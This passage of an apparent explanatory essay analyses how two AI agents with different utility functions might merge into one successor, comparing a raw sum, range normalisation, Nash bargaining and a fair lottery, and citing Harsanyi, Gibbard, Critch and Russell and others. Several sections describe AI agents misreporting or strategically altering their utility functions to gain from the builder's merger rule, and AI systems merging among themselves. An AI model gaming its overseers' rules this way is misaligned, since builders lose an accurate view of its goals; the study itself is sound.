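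The meaning of the numbers in the theorem is disputed even when the agents are people. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), the economist Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that a person's utility, as revealed by choices under risk, might be the square root of their well-being, so adding utilities would not be the same as adding well-being. This objection matters less to A, which wants a high value of √x and doesn't need the successor's total to measure anything good. But it means that A and B cannot defend equal weights as fair merely because the numbers in front of the two functions are equal.

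### Four merger rules

The agents therefore need a rule that sets the weights or chooses an outcome in some other way. Four such rules are a plain sum, a sum after range normalisation, Nash's bargaining solution and a lottery. The table shows the outcome of each when A brings the utility function √x to the merger and B brings √(100 − x).

| Merger rule | What the successor does | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
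|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | splits the units 50-50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Sum after range normalisation | splits the units 50-50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Nash bargaining solution | splits the units 50-50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Fair lottery | gives all 100 units to one goal | 5 | 5 |

Under a **raw sum**, the successor adds the two functions without rescaling them and maximises √x + √(100 − x). The total is 14.14 at an even split. It falls to 14.07 at 60-40 and 13.42 at 80-20, because the units A gains are worth less to A than they were to B. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes adding up utilities as the most commonly accepted method in fields from the social sciences to AI development. But the total depends on the scale of each function, as the earlier comparison of √x with 10√x showed.

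**Sum after range normalisation.** Range normalisation rescales each function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. A's and B's utilities both run from 0 to 10, so both are divided by 10. This doesn't change which split gives the highest total, so the successor again chooses 50-50. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead for giving all functions the same variance, a measure of how widely their values are spread, as the most plausible way of giving everyone an equal say. A's and B's functions are mirror images, so that method would also lead to an even split.

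**Nash bargaining solution.** The mathematician John Nash's rule selects the outcome with the highest product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if negotiations fail. If failure leaves both agents with 0, the successor maximises √x × √(100 − x). The product is 50 at an even split, 49 at 60-40 and 40 at 80-20. If failure means the destructive fight described earlier, each agent's disagreement utility is 4.47, and the best split is still 50-50.

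If A has a 60% chance of winning that fight, its disagreement utility rises to 5.37 and B's falls to 3.58. The Nash solution then gives A about 59 units. A weighted sum with a weight of about 0.55 on A's function would produce the same split, but nobody had to choose that weight. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls this a collective normalisation, because the scale given to one function also depends on the other. Range normalisation is an individual method by the same classification, because it rescales A's function without using B's.

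**Fair lottery.** A and B toss a coin, and the successor adopts the winner's utility function. Each agent has an even chance of getting 10 or 0, so its expected utility is 5. That is as good to A as 25 units for certain, so the lottery leaves each agent with the equivalent of half its share in an even split. The lottery's weakness is that it rules out a compromise, which both agents would prefer. If A and B instead valued a split at x and 100 − x respectively, so that every unit was worth the same, the lottery would be worth 50 to each of them, the same as an even split.

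The three rules that split the units agree here only because A and B are equally strong and have functions of the same shape. For such agents, the even split is the only efficient outcome that treats both alike. The rules use the functions in different ways, so they can give different splits if one agent brings something different to the merger.

### When a coin flip is better than any compromise

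The lottery's weakness disappears when no compromise is worth having. In Dai's example, a paperclip AI and a staple AI each need at least 60% of the universe to score 1 rather than 0, so no division can satisfy both.

Suppose they merge into an AI that gives their two utility functions equal weight, and that this AI has a 90% chance of success if it goes for paperclips and an 88% chance if it goes for staples. Paperclips then have an expected utility of 0.90, staples 0.88, and a coin flip between them 0.89, so the merged AI will always go for paperclips. Dai points out that if both sides know these chances beforehand, the staple AI will refuse to merge, because its slight disadvantage would leave it with nothing it wants.

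Giving staples a slightly higher weight doesn't help. Either paperclips still come out ahead, or staples do and the paperclip AI refuses to merge. The only exception is one exact ratio of weights at which the two tie, leaving the merged AI indifferent between paperclips, staples and the coin flip. It could flip the coin but would have no reason to, and the smallest change in its estimates would break the tie. This is consistent with Critch and Russell's result, since all three options, including the coin flip, maximise a weighted sum at that ratio.

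An agent that maximises expected utility can never value a random mixture of two options above both of them. But the original AIs need a successor that does, because only the coin flip gives each of them a reasonable chance. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be unable to agree on a rational successor but able to agree on an "irrational" one. Some critics of Harsanyi question the same part of the theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond (1967) in connection with rejecting independence, the axiom that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others does not change which of them is better.

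The AIs can get the result they need without building an irrational successor if they flip the coin first. On heads they build an AI that wants only paperclips, and on tails one that wants only staples. Either successor will be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Before the toss, the paperclip AI has a 45% chance of reaching its goal and the staple AI has a 44% chance. The loser will want to back out, so the arrangement works only if neither AI can stop construction after the toss.

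A fair coin also makes sense only if the two agents are about equally strong. An AI with a 70% chance of reaching its goal by force would refuse a merger that gave it a 45% chance.

Nash's rule works in both examples if lotteries are allowed as well as fixed outcomes. Suppose the merged AI is certain to achieve whichever goal it pursues, and both AIs get 0 if they fail to agree. Any fixed division of the universe leaves at least one AI with 0, so the product of their gains is 0. Flipping a fair coin to choose the goal gives each AI an expected utility of 0.5, and the product is 0.25, the highest possible. In the 100-unit example, the even split has the higher product, 50 compared with 25 for the fair lottery.

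A milder version of the same problem affects agents that value every unit equally. If A's utility is x and B's is 100 − x, a successor that weights them equally is indifferent between all splits, since the total is always 100. If A's weight is even slightly higher, A gets everything. Critch lists this among the open problems of negotiating over a joint AI, and suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that a single outcome is best. For example, if A and B both agreed to count n units as n − 0.001n², equal weights would lead to an even split. The agents would be changing their goals before merging, but both would know about the change and benefit from it.

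### When the agents disagree about the facts

So far, A and B have wanted different things but agreed about how the world works. Dai's definition of a merger also covered beliefs, with the successor using an average of the two agents' prior probabilities. Dai later described a case where this goes wrong.

Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% confident of its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ. If they stay separate, each will try its guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, so trying one would be worth only 1.35, and it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

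Averaging the beliefs is one mistake, and Critch and Russell show that keeping the weights on the two utility functions fixed is another. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

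If the robot always splits the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry it out, because its choice does not depend on the colour. It always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, always gives her the whole cake if her weight is higher, and always gives it to Bob if her weight is lower.

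Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal successor must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, updated on what the successor has seen. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party's beliefs gave to those observations. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and the cake turns out to be red, which Alice had thought 90% likely and Bob 10%. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is more than two thirds, so the robot gives her the cake.

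If both parties hold the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes. The result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum, which is why fixed weights are enough in the original 100-unit example.

Suppose instead that A and B disagree about some future observation as strongly as Alice and Bob do about the cake. With equal starting weights, the successor will spend 98.8 units on the goal of whichever agent was right and 1.2 on the other's. Each agent, by its own beliefs, expects 0.9 × 9.94 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 9.06, compared with 7.07 from an even split. They cannot both be right to be so confident. Someone who thought the two observations equally likely would expect each agent to get only 5.52, and would advise them to split the units evenly.

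The result therefore depends on A and B still disagreeing after learning each other's beliefs. Critch calls this assumption unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, because she would then treat his opinion as evidence. She might even accept a lower weight in exchange for his information. The agents must also make the deal before the question is settled. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares such deals to insurance, which a homeowner can't buy after lightning has struck the house.

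The merger therefore depends on A's beliefs as well as its utility function and its strength. Critch notes that players may have an incentive to misstate any of these, for instance by exaggerating how well they would do without a deal, and leaves it to future work to find a method that removes the incentive.

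## How changing one's goals beforehand changes the merged agent

Suppose A knows that B will bring its original utility function, √(100 − x), to the merger. With B's function and the merger rule fixed, each function that A could adopt leads to one particular successor, so A chooses a successor by choosing a function. If A keeps its original function, √x, it gets one of these successors, but it might prefer another. A judges all of them by √x, whichever function it would have to adopt to get them.

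### When a change pays

As before, u is A's original function, u′ is the one it adopts, v is B's function and M is the merger rule. A has an incentive to change its goals if there is some u′ for which

E[ u | the successor acts on M(u′, v) ] − E[ u | the successor acts on M(u, v) ] > c

The left-hand side is what A gains from merging with u′ instead of u, and c on the right is what A loses by making the change. Both are measured by A's original function, u.

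Miller and colleagues similarly say that an AI that deals with other agents should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off according to its current one, u. If the behaviour that u′ recommends does better by u, then it was already the best behaviour under u, so they ask why the AI wouldn't just behave that way and keep u. Their answer is that the best behaviour under u can include changing u. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might shoot you unless you change what you want. In a merger, the same reasoning applies without a villain, because the builder reads A's utility function directly.

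The loss c comes mostly from the period before the merger and from the chance that it never happens. Suppose A replaces √x with x, and there is a 10% chance that the merger will fail and leave A with the earlier choice between a certain 40 units and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The modified A takes the gamble, which is worth 5 by √x, instead of the certain 40 units, which are worth 6.32. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1.32, or 0.13. If the change would raise the value of a completed merger from 7.07 to 8.16, the expected gain is 0.9 × 1.09, or 0.98, and A should make the change.

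Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, in which agents usually lie about their preferences instead of changing them. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, says that a person manipulates a voting system if misrepresenting their preferences gets them a result that they truly prefer to the result of reporting honestly. The merger rule uses only the function it receives, so a falsely reported u′ and an actually adopted u′ produce the same successor. The economists' theorems therefore apply to A, apart from the cost. A rule is strategy-proof if the left-hand side of the condition is at most zero for all u, u′ and v.

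### A raw sum

If A multiplies its function by k, a successor that adds up the two functions will maximise k√x + √(100 − x). It moves units to A's goal as long as the next unit adds more to A's term than it takes from B's. The two effects balance when k/√x = 1/√(100 − x), which gives

x = 100k² / (1 + k²)

| A multiplies √x by | A's share | Value to A by √x | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
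| 2 | 80 | 8.94 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 90 | 9.49 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 9.95 | 1.00 |

There is no best k, because a larger one always gets A a little more. (Adding a constant doesn't help. With √x + 1,000, every split scores 1,000 more than before and the even split still comes out on top.)

A's preferences haven't changed, so A loses nothing if the merger falls through. The change is also hard to call dishonest, since A could say just as truthfully that its function had been 3√x from the start.

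Multiplying A's function by k has the same effect as giving it a weight of k/(1 + k). For k = 2 that is two thirds, the weight that gave A 80 units when A and B bargained over weights. In practice, each agent sets its own weight under a raw sum, even though the rule appears to weight them equally.

### A sum after range normalisation

The obvious fix is to normalise both functions before adding them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this is the only rule satisfying a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. Multiplying a function by k then has no effect, because 3√x and √x both become √x/10.

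A can still change the shape of its function. Suppose it adopts one that is worth 1 if A's goal gets at least 99 units, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation leaves that function unchanged because it already runs from 0 to 1, while B's function becomes √(100 − x)/10. If the successor gives A's goal 99 units, the total is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If it gives A's goal any less, A's term is 0 and B's is at most 1, so the total is at most 1. The successor therefore gives 99 units to A's goal, which the original A values at 9.95, and one unit to B's.

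Normalisation fixes the total amount that a function can gain or lose, but not where in the range the gains fall. After normalisation, A's original function gets 0.71 of its total from the first 50 units and only 0.29 from the last 50, so the successor can take those last 50 away with a fairly small loss in the function's value. By contrast, the adopted function loses its entire value if A's share drops from 99 to 98.

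Any threshold below 100 works the same way. At exactly 100, the successor would be indifferent between giving everything to A's goal and giving everything to B's, so A should leave B something. Letting the successor use lotteries doesn't help B, because a lottery's expected total lies between the totals of its outcomes.

This change is riskier for A than multiplying by 3. If the merger fell through, the modified A would turn down a certain 90 units for a 1% chance of 100, because 90 units are worth nothing to it. Measured by √x, it would be giving up a value of 9.49 for an expected value of 0.1.

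The merger rule might exclude such extreme functions. Economists often consider only concave functions, for which each further unit is worth no more than the one before. Sobel makes this assumption in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, which studies the same rule. The assumption limits how much A can take, but A still has an incentive to change its goals. If A adopts the straight line x, which becomes x/100, the successor maximises x/100 + √(100 − x)/10 and gives A's goal 75 units.

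A can do better with a function that rises in a straight line up to 82.8 units and is flat after that. A then gets 82.8 units, worth 9.10. No concave function can get A more, because if such a function runs from 0 to 1, the last of x units adds at most 1/x. Beyond 82.8 units, that is less than B's function loses when the unit goes to A instead of B.

A might also gain by dropping a preference. Suppose A's original function also assigns −90 to a catastrophe that would destroy all 100 units, and that the successor can easily avoid this catastrophe. A's utilities then range from −90 to 10, so the rule divides them by 100, while it still divides B's by 10. A change in B's utility now counts ten times as much in the total as an equal change in A's, and A's goal gets about one unit. If A changes the catastrophe's utility to 0 before merging, the same as for any other way of getting nothing, its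 share goes back up to 50. The successor will still avoid the catastrophe, since it would leave both goals with nothing.

A's feelings about an event that won't happen can therefore decide how the successor divides the units. This is hard to avoid in a rule of this kind because, as Dhillon and Mertens point out in their abstract, to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another, we have to compare both with other options.

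### The Nash bargaining solution

Assume for now that failing to merge is worth 0 to both agents, so that Nash's rule maximises the product of their utilities. Rescaling doesn't affect this rule either, since multiplying A's function by 3 triples every product and leaves the best split the same. But if A adopts the utility function x while B keeps √(100 − x), the successor maximises x√(100 − x). The product is highest when A's goal gets 66.7 units, worth 8.16 to the original A, and B's goal gets 33.3, worth 5.77 to B.

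Under the rule, the successor moves a unit from B's goal to A's whenever this raises A's utility by a larger percentage than it lowers B's. If A's utility function is √x, the successor stops at an even split, where one more unit would raise A's utility by about 1% and lower B's by about 1%. If A changes its function to x beforehand, that same unit would raise A's utility by 2%, so the successor keeps moving units until A's goal has 66.7, where both percentages are 1.5%.

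Replacing √x with x makes a difference, even though both functions rank larger shares above smaller ones and nobody is gambling, because Nash's rule uses the shape of each function as well as its ranking. That shape describes the agent's attitude to risk, and A has made itself less cautious. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* considers a bargaining rule that uses only the rankings. Such a rule could give different slices to two people who both want more cake only if one of them would fare better without an agreement.

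#### Why caution is a disadvantage

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved the general result that, under Nash's rule, replacing an agent with a more risk-averse one gives its opponent more, whoever the opponent is. One agent is more risk-averse than another if any gamble that is bad for the second is even worse for the first. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the result.

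Rausser and Simon's version assumes that both agents maximise expected utility, that each cares only about its own share, and that a breakdown in bargaining gives both the worst outcome. It also assumes that their utility functions are smooth and strictly concave, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. A's two functions do not quite meet these assumptions, since x is a straight line and √x is infinitely steep at zero. The direct calculation still gives the result the theorem would suggest.

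If a less cautious function is better, A will want to know how far to go. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) addresses this question for two agents who divide a single good and may present only concave functions. Each does best by presenting a straight line, whatever the other presents, because a straight line makes the last unit account for the largest possible percentage of the total value. If a concave function starts at 0, the last of x units is worth no more than the average unit, so it accounts for at most 1/x of the total. A straight line reaches this limit at every share.

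An agent whose original function is x therefore has no reason to adopt any other concave function before a merger of this kind. Whether A has an incentive to change depends on both its original goals and the rule.

Rausser and Simon then argue that the link between caution and weak bargaining is fragile. Under Nash's rule, an agent's bargaining strength depends on its attitude to gambles that might end in a breakdown or something nearly as bad. They prove that for any bargainer there is another that is tougher against every opponent, even though it is more risk-averse about every gamble without that danger.

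A could use this to change very little. Suppose it adopts a function worth x/10 up to 25 units and √x − 2.5 above that. Among gambles that guarantee it at least 25 units, the modified A makes the same choices as before, because subtracting a constant doesn't change how it ranks them. But every agreement in that range is now worth 2.5 less compared with a breakdown, so each further unit is a larger percentage gain. A's share rises from 50 to 59.7, which the original A values at 7.72. That is less than A would get by adopting x, but if the merger fell through, A would act differently only when it might end up with fewer than 25 units.

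These results apply to a rule that calculates the outcome from two functions. If A and B haggled instead, with neither sure of the other's preferences, the advantage might be reversed. In the economist Martin Osborne's model of bargaining as a war of attrition, an agent may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

#### Hard demands, and what lotteries do to them

Miller and colleagues suggest a cruder change. Two agents must split $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. If one has modified itself to hate getting less than 80%, the other will probably give it $80. Nash's rule has the same effect if the successor can choose only fixed splits. Suppose A adopts a utility function worth 1 if it gets at least 80 units and 0 otherwise. Any split that gives A less than 80 has a product of 0, so the successor gives A exactly 80, and would give it 99 if the threshold were 99.

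The result changes if the successor may also choose between splits at random. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion is not always a disadvantage when agreements can be risky. So adopting a less risk-averse function isn't always better for A. The table gives the merger's value to the original A, measured by √x.

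| Function A adopts | Fixed splits only | Lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| √x (no change) | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| x | 8.16 | 8.16 |
| x² | 8.94 | 7.07 |
| 1 if x is at least 75, otherwise 0 | 8.66 | 8.66 |
| 1 if x is at least 80, otherwise 0 | 8.94 | 8.09 |
| 1 if x is at least 99, otherwise 0 | 9.95 | 5.53 |

With a threshold of 99, the successor runs a lottery in which A's goal has a 56% chance of getting 99 units, and otherwise B's goal gets all 100. The modified A doesn't mind this gamble, but the original A would have been better off keeping its goals.

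The lottery appears because the successor can always mix in a small chance of giving everything to B's goal. A 1% chance lowers A's adopted utility by about 1%, but it raises B's utility by more than 1% whenever B has less than half of its maximum, so the product goes up. B therefore always ends up with an expected utility of at least 5. This requires an average of at least 25 units for B's goal, which leaves at most 75 for A's. To the original A, no gamble that averages 75 units is worth more than a certain 75, which has a utility of 8.66. A threshold of 75 is therefore the best change available to A, and anything greedier leaves it worse off.

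#### Changing the value of failure

That limit assumes that a breakdown is as bad for the modified A as getting no units. Suppose A and B originally value every unit equally, so their functions are x and 100 − x. With a disagreement value of 0 for both, Nash's rule maximises x(100 − x) and splits the units evenly. If A's disagreement value is 40, the rule maximises (x − 40)(100 − x), and A's share rises to 70. In effect, A first receives the 40 it could have had anyway, and the two split the other 60 evenly.

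A could raise its disagreement value by becoming stronger, so that it would get 40 units if the talks failed. Or it could modify itself to value staying unmerged as highly as 40 units, even though it would still get no units if they failed. If the rule takes the disagreement value from the function A has adopted, both methods get A 70 units.

The second method leaves A's original goal with nothing if the talks fail. It also gives A an incentive to ask for too much. A disagreement value of 98 would get A 99 units, and B would no longer be guaranteed half its maximum. At 100 or above, no split is better for the modified A than refusing, so the agents don't merge.

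### The fair lottery

Under the fair lottery, A can't change its chance of winning by changing its function. If A loses, the successor ignores A's function. If A wins, the successor maximises only that function, as A would if it went on alone, so no function would give a better result by the standard of √x than √x itself. If A had switched to x and won, the successor would still spend all 100 units on A's goal, but if A had switched to the threshold of 99, the successor might stop at 99. A can't gain by changing its goals, so any disadvantage of changing them is a reason to keep them.

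Under this rule, each agent expects only 5, whereas an even split would give both of them 7.07. Gibbard's results greatly restrict which rules could both leave A no reason to change its goals and reach the even split.

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had already proved, independently, that if a voting rule doesn't use chance and nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences, then either one voter is a dictator or the rule can only choose between the same two outcomes. In his 1977 paper, Gibbard asks whether adding chance makes better rules possible. His first example of a rule that nobody can manipulate is to draw one ballot at random and choose whatever it ranks first, which with two voters is the fair lottery. The second is to draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them. He calls these examples unattractive, then proves that every rule that nobody can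 manipulate is a random mixture of rules much like them, in each of which either a single voter has all the influence or only two outcomes are possible.

Two corollaries bear on A and B. Both assume at least three alternatives:

- If a strategy-proof rule never chooses an outcome when everyone prefers some other outcome, it must pick a dictator at random, with fixed chances.
- If it never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer some other lottery, a single voter must be dictator with certainty.

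The fair lottery satisfies the first requirement because the winner takes everything, so no other split would suit both agents better. It fails the second because both agents would prefer a certain even split before the toss. Under Gibbard's assumptions, the only strategy-proof rules that meet the second requirement give the whole successor to one agent, chosen in advance, so the other agent would have no reason to merge.

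#### How far the theorem reaches

Gibbard assumes a finite list of alternatives. This is a minor restriction here, because there are only 101 possible splits if A and B divide the resources in whole units. He also assumes that voters submit only rankings, whereas A and B submit numbers, but a rule that uses the numbers can't do much better. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a new proof of an unpublished theorem by Aanund Hylland about rules that take whole utility functions, normalised to run from 0 to 1. Hylland required only that if every agent has the same favourite, the rule chooses it with certainty. With at least three alternatives, the only strategy-proof rules that do this are random dictatorships.

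Dutta and colleagues illustrate the drawback with 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all have the same second choice. Drawing a ballot never selects that second choice, although it is an obvious compromise. The lottery likewise never chooses the even split, because it is neither agent's favourite.

They also found that other strategy-proof rules become possible if any two different utilities must differ by some minimum amount. But as that minimum shrinks towards zero, those rules approach random dictatorship.

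Gibbard's voters can't be indifferent between two alternatives, but Dai's paperclip AI doesn't care whether it gets 60% of the universe or all of it. If it wins the toss, its successor could leave 40% for somebody else and satisfy the paperclip AI's goals just as well. Gibbard admits that his main theorem fails when voters can express indifference. His counterexample is a rule under which one voter is a dictator and a second, the "prime henchman", breaks the dictator's ties. He still thinks the theorem matters, because even a rule that accepts ties must behave like one of his unattractive mixtures whenever nobody is indifferent. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that random dictatorship can't be extended to allow ties while remaining both efficient and strategy-proof, even by a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

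The most important assumption for A and B is that the agents might have any preferences at all. In the 100-unit example, everyone knows that A wants more units for its goal and B wants more for its own. A rule could then ignore both utility functions and always split the units evenly. A would have no reason to change its goals, and each agent would get a utility of 7.07. This rule fails Hylland's requirement because it would split the units evenly even if both agents most wanted a 30-70 split. That failure doesn't affect A and B, because they never have the same favourite split.

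A fixed split works well here only because it suits two square-root agents. For Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, a coin toss would be far better than an even split, which would be worthless. The builder would have to learn something about the agents' utility functions to choose between the two rules, and if the choice depends on those functions, an agent may again gain by changing its own.

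## What happens when both agents change their goals

B can do the same calculations as A. If both change their goals before the merger, the best function for each to adopt may depend on the one the other adopts. The agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if neither agent could do better, by its original function, if it alone switched to another. (This is different from the Nash bargaining solution.) Under the fair lottery, both agents can keep their original functions, but the other three rules are more complicated.

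### A raw sum

If A multiplies its function by k and B multiplies its own by m, the successor maximises k√x + m√(100 − x), and A's goal gets

x = 100k² / (k² + m²)

Only the ratio of k to m matters, so if both agents multiply by 3, they split the units evenly, as they would if neither had multiplied. But if B multiplies by 3, A does better to multiply by 30, which gets it 99 units, and B then does better to multiply by 300. No pair of multipliers is an equilibrium, because each agent would always gain by choosing a larger one.

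The race does no damage in itself, but the outcome depends on accidents, such as which agent submits its function last or can store the longer number. If the builder set a maximum multiplier, both agents would use it and return to an even split.

### A sum after range normalisation

Suppose each agent either keeps its original function or adopts the earlier all-or-nothing function with a threshold of 99 units. The table shows the merger's value to A and then to B, measured by each agent's original function.

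| | B keeps its function | B adopts the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its function** | 7.07, 7.07 | 1, 9.95 |
| **A adopts the threshold** | 9.95, 1 | about 5 to 5.5 each |

If both agents adopt the threshold, the successor can meet only one agent's threshold and is indifferent about which. Suppose it tosses a coin. If the winner's goal gets 99 units and the loser's gets 1, each agent's expected utility is 5.47. If the winner's goal gets all 100, each agent's expected utility is 5.

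The agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which betrayal means changing one's goals. If both change their goals, a merger that would have split the units becomes very similar to the fair lottery.

If the builder accepts only concave functions, the agents instead compete by asking for less. Against an unmodified B, A's best concave function rose in a straight line up to 82.8 units and then stayed flat. If B adopts the same function, A can do better by asking for slightly less, say 82 units. A's function then gains 1/82 per unit, more than B's 1/82.8, so the successor satisfies A first. B can undercut A in the same way, and this continues until both functions level off at 50. Neither agent can then gain by changing again, because beyond 50 units any concave function of A's would gain less per unit than the 1/50 that B's would lose.

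Each agent's goal gets 50 units, worth 7.07, but the successor differs from the one the original functions would have produced. If it found another 20 units, it would have no use for them, because both adopted functions are already at their maximum. The original A and B would each have wanted 10 of them.

### The Nash bargaining solution

If the builder accepts only concave functions, Crawford and Varian's result applies to both agents, so both adopt linear functions, x for A and 100 − x for B. The product x(100 − x) is highest at x = 50, where both agents get 7.07 again.

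The two changes cancel out only because A and B started out equally cautious. Suppose B had valued every unit equally from the start. With the original functions, Nash's rule would give A's goal 33.3 units. If both agents may change their goals, B gains nothing by changing, but A adopts a linear function and its share rises to 50 units. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) makes this point about a similar example, in which the procedure favours the more risk-averse agent because that agent has more room to distort its function.

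#### An even split but a different successor

Nash's rule selects a split, but the successor may have many decisions to make after that. Suppose the builder gives the successor the equally weighted sum of the two adopted functions as its goal. If both functions are straight lines, that sum is the same for every split, so the successor has no reason to prefer 50-50 to giving everything to B's goal.

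A and B can deal with this by writing the division into the terms of the merger, for instance by requiring the successor to spend half of whatever it has on each goal. If they don't, the successor will consider many other splits just as good as the even one they bargained for.

Even with a written division, the successor lacks the agents' original caution. Suppose it can keep its 100 units or stake them on an even chance of 240 units or nothing. It maximizes expected units, so it takes the gamble, which has an expected value of 120. By A's original function, half of 100 units is worth 7.07, while an even chance of half of 240 is worth 5.48, and B loses just as much. Critch's suggestion of bending the two straight lines very slightly would settle the division, but with the small bend used earlier, the successor would still gamble. To prevent this, the agents would have to write their original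 attitude to risk into the merger as well, or have the successor use their original functions once the rule has chosen the split.

#### If any function is allowed

Gómez argues that an agent willing to misrepresent its utility function has no reason to limit itself to concave functions unless an arbitrator requires it. In his version of the game, the rule gives the agents a fixed split if the pairs of adopted utilities they could reach form a convex region. Otherwise, a fair coin toss decides which agent gets everything.

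When both agents change their goals, any efficient split can be an equilibrium if both agents, by their original utility functions, like it at least as much as the coin toss. For A and B, the coin toss has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 units for certain, so any split from 25-75 to 75-25 is possible.

The coin toss can be an equilibrium too. Suppose both agents adopt the goal of maximizing their share raised to the power of 2.5. Nash's rule guarantees each agent at least half of its maximum adopted utility, and B reaches half only when it gets about 76 units. If A alone switched to a more moderate goal, it would get at most 24 units, worth 4.9 by its original goal. A does slightly better by keeping the adopted goal and taking the coin toss, although an even split would be worth 7.07 to each agent.

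Gómez also proves that in every equilibrium with a fixed split, the adopted utilities trade off along a straight line. When both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change in the split that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A successor that adds the two is therefore indifferent between all splits, as it was when both agents adopted linear utilities.

### Several goods

When agents divide more than one good, they can also distort which goods they prefer. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) studies two agents who divide any number of goods and may present any increasing, concave utility function. Its result covers a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get.

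Sobel compared the outcome with a market in which both agents have equal budgets. Suppose there are 100 units of energy and 100 of metal. A values a unit of energy at 2 and a unit of metal at 1, and B values them the other way round. If both goods cost the same, A buys all the energy and B buys all the metal. Each agent values what it bought at 200, but would value half of each good at only 150. Sobel proved that any allocation such a market would produce from the agents' true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which the agents distort their preferences. With a single good, agents with equal budgets buy equal amounts, which is the even split that A and B reached above.

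The agents can distort their functions and still reach a division that reflects what they originally wanted. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because there may be other equilibria. Gómez notes that nobody had characterised all the equilibria for the case where agents may also distort their preferences between goods. For the range-normalised sum, Sobel later proved the same result for any number of agents and gave conditions under which there are no other equilibrium outcomes without randomisation.

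### How often a distorted function beats the true one

The incentive to act on a different utility function also arises outside these merger rules. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game of a certain kind, and for almost every family of distortions to a player's utility function, the player gains from some degree of distortion. A family might, for example, range from spite through indifference to altruism. The theorem doesn't specify which direction helps, and the helpful degree may be small.

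One of their examples shows why. Two agents each choose how much to produce. An agent that produces x while the other produces y earns

(14 − x − 0.8y) × x

(The numbers are illustrative.) If both agents maximise their true earnings, each produces 5 and earns 25. Suppose one agent is slightly overconfident and acts as if the 14 were 14.1. If the other didn't react, the overconfident agent would produce 5.05 and lose only 0.0025, because small mistakes near the best choice barely reduce earnings. But the other agent sees the bias and produces less, which raises the overconfident agent's earnings to about 25.09.

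A larger bias leads to another prisoner's dilemma. If one agent acts as if the 14 were 16, it earns 25.9 and the other earns 20.5. If both do so, each earns 21.2, compared with 25 if neither does. The theorem compares a distorted player with an undistorted one facing the same undistorted opponent, so it does not guarantee that both players gain when both are distorted.

The result also assumes that players choose from a continuous range of actions, and that each game has an equilibrium without randomisation in which no player is at the limit of that range. It assumes that players can see each other's preferences too, although Heifetz and colleagues show that in the production example the distortion survives if they see them imperfectly. The argument can fail if a player is already at a limit. For example, under Nash's rule, an agent with a straight-line function can't switch to a less cautious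 one if only concave functions are allowed.

In a merger, A submits a function and the successor acts from then on. The closest case in Heifetz and colleagues' work is a player that hires a delegate with different preferences to play for it. They prove that this benefits the player in almost every such game. A's adopted function is like a delegate sent to the bargaining. A may even avoid the small loss from its own distorted behaviour, because it need not act before the merger.

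### Two agents that each insist on 80

Miller and colleagues also consider what happens if both agents in their $100 example have modified themselves to hate getting less than 80%. They get nothing. Translated into units, with the same order of payoffs as before, the choice looks like this:

| | B keeps its function | B insists on 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its function** | 7.07, 7.07 | 4.47, 8.94 |
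| **A insists on 80** | 8.94, 4.47 | 0, 0 |

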